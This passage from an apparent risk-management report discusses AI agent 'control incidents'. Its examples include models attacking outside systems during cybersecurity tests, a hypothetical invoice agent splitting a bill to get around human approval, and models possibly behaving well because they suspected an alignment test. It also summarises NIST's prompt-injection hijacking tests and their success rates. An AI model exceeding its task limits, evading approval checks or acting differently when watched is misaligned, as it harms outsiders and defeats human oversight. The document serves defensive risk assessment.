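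The low rates are hard to interpret for two other reasons. The newer Claude models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that they were in a test of their alignment (whether they act as intended), and they may have behaved well because of that suspicion. GPT-6 Astra concluded in 89% of runs that the results from its tools were fabricated, and it might act differently if it believed they were real.

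### What reviewers could find and what testers could find

The table lists the causes of the two incidents. A reviewer could have confirmed the first four by examining the setup, but confirming the last required running the model.

| Cause | Step that could have raised it | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| An open connection that nobody knew about (Anthropic) | GovTech's capability test; MAESTRO's layer 4 | Try to reach an outside address from the test machine |
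| An outdated decision to allow internet access (AISI) | NIST's return to Map; the Cloud Security Alliance's periodic review | Check when someone last made the decision, and for which model |
| No clear ban on outside targets (both) | Map 3.3, on the scope of the application | Read the agent's instructions |
| A task that seemed impossible within its limits (some AISI runs) | The Cloud Security Alliance's entry on completion bias | Have a person solve it by the intended route |
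| A tendency to attack outsiders to finish the task (both) | OWASP's entry on rogue agents; the joint guidance's behaviour risks | Run the model many times in a simulation |

A team could have listed the last cause without any testing. Using STPA, for example, it would have asked what happens if the agent takes an action when it should not. But the team would have had no basis for estimating how likely this was, and someone could easily have dismissed it as far-fetched. The EU's Code of Practice treats propensities as a source of risk and requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate these propensities.

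Testing reveals a tendency only if testers create a situation that brings it out. Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests did not predict the incidents. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. It has since added such a test, but thinks other gaps probably remain.

Once testers know about a situation, they can test the next model in it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests that AISI ran before the model's public release. GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. Because the tests were simulated, they put no real software project at risk.

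The company with the invoice agent could work in the same order. The engineer's list already includes the risk that the agent splits a $9,000 bill to avoid the approval queue. She could build a copy of the payment system that moves no money, give the agent an overdue $9,000 bill, make the approver unavailable, and run the test 100 times. If the agent waits every time, the true rate of splitting under those conditions is probably below 3%. She should also check why it waited, because an agent that looked for a way to split the bill and failed is more worrying than one that recognised the limit.

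### Incidents without an attacker

In their October 2026 practices, NIST, NSA and CISA call such failures "control incidents" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent's actions. The definition covers actions that undermine human oversight as well as those that break the operator's limits on the task.

Under the agencies' definition, the limits can be "explicit or implicit". Anthropic's instructions didn't say which systems were off limits, and AISI had not told its agents to leave outsiders alone, but both cases appear to qualify as control incidents because the operators plainly did not intend attacks on outsiders. If only written rules counted, a company could avoid control incidents by writing fewer rules.

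An AI agent causes a control incident, whereas a cybersecurity incident targets a system or its information. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's database. An agent that splits a bill causes a control incident even though it damages no computer system.

Several methods already have a category close to this one, but most combine it with something else.

| Method | Closest category | How well it fits |
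|---|---|---|
| Politano's taxonomy | Autonomous policy violation | Closely: attacks have a separate category |
| GovTech's register | The agent fails by itself | Partly: it includes ordinary errors |
| OWASP Top 10 | Rogue agents | Partly: it includes agents that an attacker has compromised |
| Joint guidance | Behaviour risks | Partly: one example involves a malicious insider |
| IMDA's framework | Unauthorised actions | Partly: it describes the outcome, whatever the cause |
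| Trait profile | Completion bias | Partly: it covers one reason an agent might break a limit |

NIST's Generative AI Profile has no such category, and NIST's draft taxonomy of attacks focuses on attackers. A team using Map or ISO/IEC 23894 can record the risk but has to think of it unprompted. The double payment and the stalled supplier, the two cases that were hardest for the security methods, probably aren't control incidents either, because in both the agent does roughly what the company told it to do.

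The agencies also define a near-miss, an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable risk of one. If the invoice agent tried to split a bill and the payment system refused, that would be a near-miss. Near-misses could help with the shortage of data on likelihood, since they should be more common than incidents and do less harm.

Some of the ten voluntary practices directly address the causes of the two cases. Under these practices, operators should state the scope of a task clearly, restrict network access to a list of approved addresses where possible, and expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. An engineer may consider an open connection a minor flaw if she assumes that the agent will stay within its task, but she would consider it much more serious if she followed the last practice and expected the agent to find it.

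Organisations still lack a common way to record such events. The agencies leave severity scores for future work, so two companies could classify the same event differently. NIST published its report on the May workshop, IR 8621, on 2 November 2026. The workshop followed from the federal AI Action Plan. In *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) told the participants that the plan aims to build AI into existing incident response practice. NIST lists sharing incident information and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work. Shared records would allow coverage studies, which nobody has yet done.

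### New attacks on a known weakness

A team can also list the right risk and badly underestimate it. In January 2025 NIST published tests of agent hijacking, in which an attacker uses prompt injection to make an agent carry out a harmful task. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and worked in simulated settings such as an office and a bank. The strongest previously known attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers then developed new attacks for this agent, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time. When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

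The model is long out of date, so these percentages don't describe current agents. But the adaptive attacks cited in responses to NIST's 2026 request for information show that the pattern has persisted.

Threat lists rightly included prompt injection before these tests were run. But it would have been a mistake to test an agent only with published attacks and treat their success rate as the risk's likelihood. Suppose the invoice agent receives ten hidden instructions a year and each success costs $40,000, the engineer's earlier estimate. The company should expect to lose $44,000 a year at a success rate of 11%, and $324,000 at 81%. Under GovTech's selection rule, a team that used the lower rate might even drop the risk from its list of those that need controls. A company that relies on a threat list should therefore have testers write new attacks against its own defences.

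Taint tracing depends much less on knowing the attacks in advance, because the engineer treats every supplier's PDF as untrusted. A phone call to confirm a new bank account works equally well against known and new hidden instructions, provided the agent cannot skip the call.
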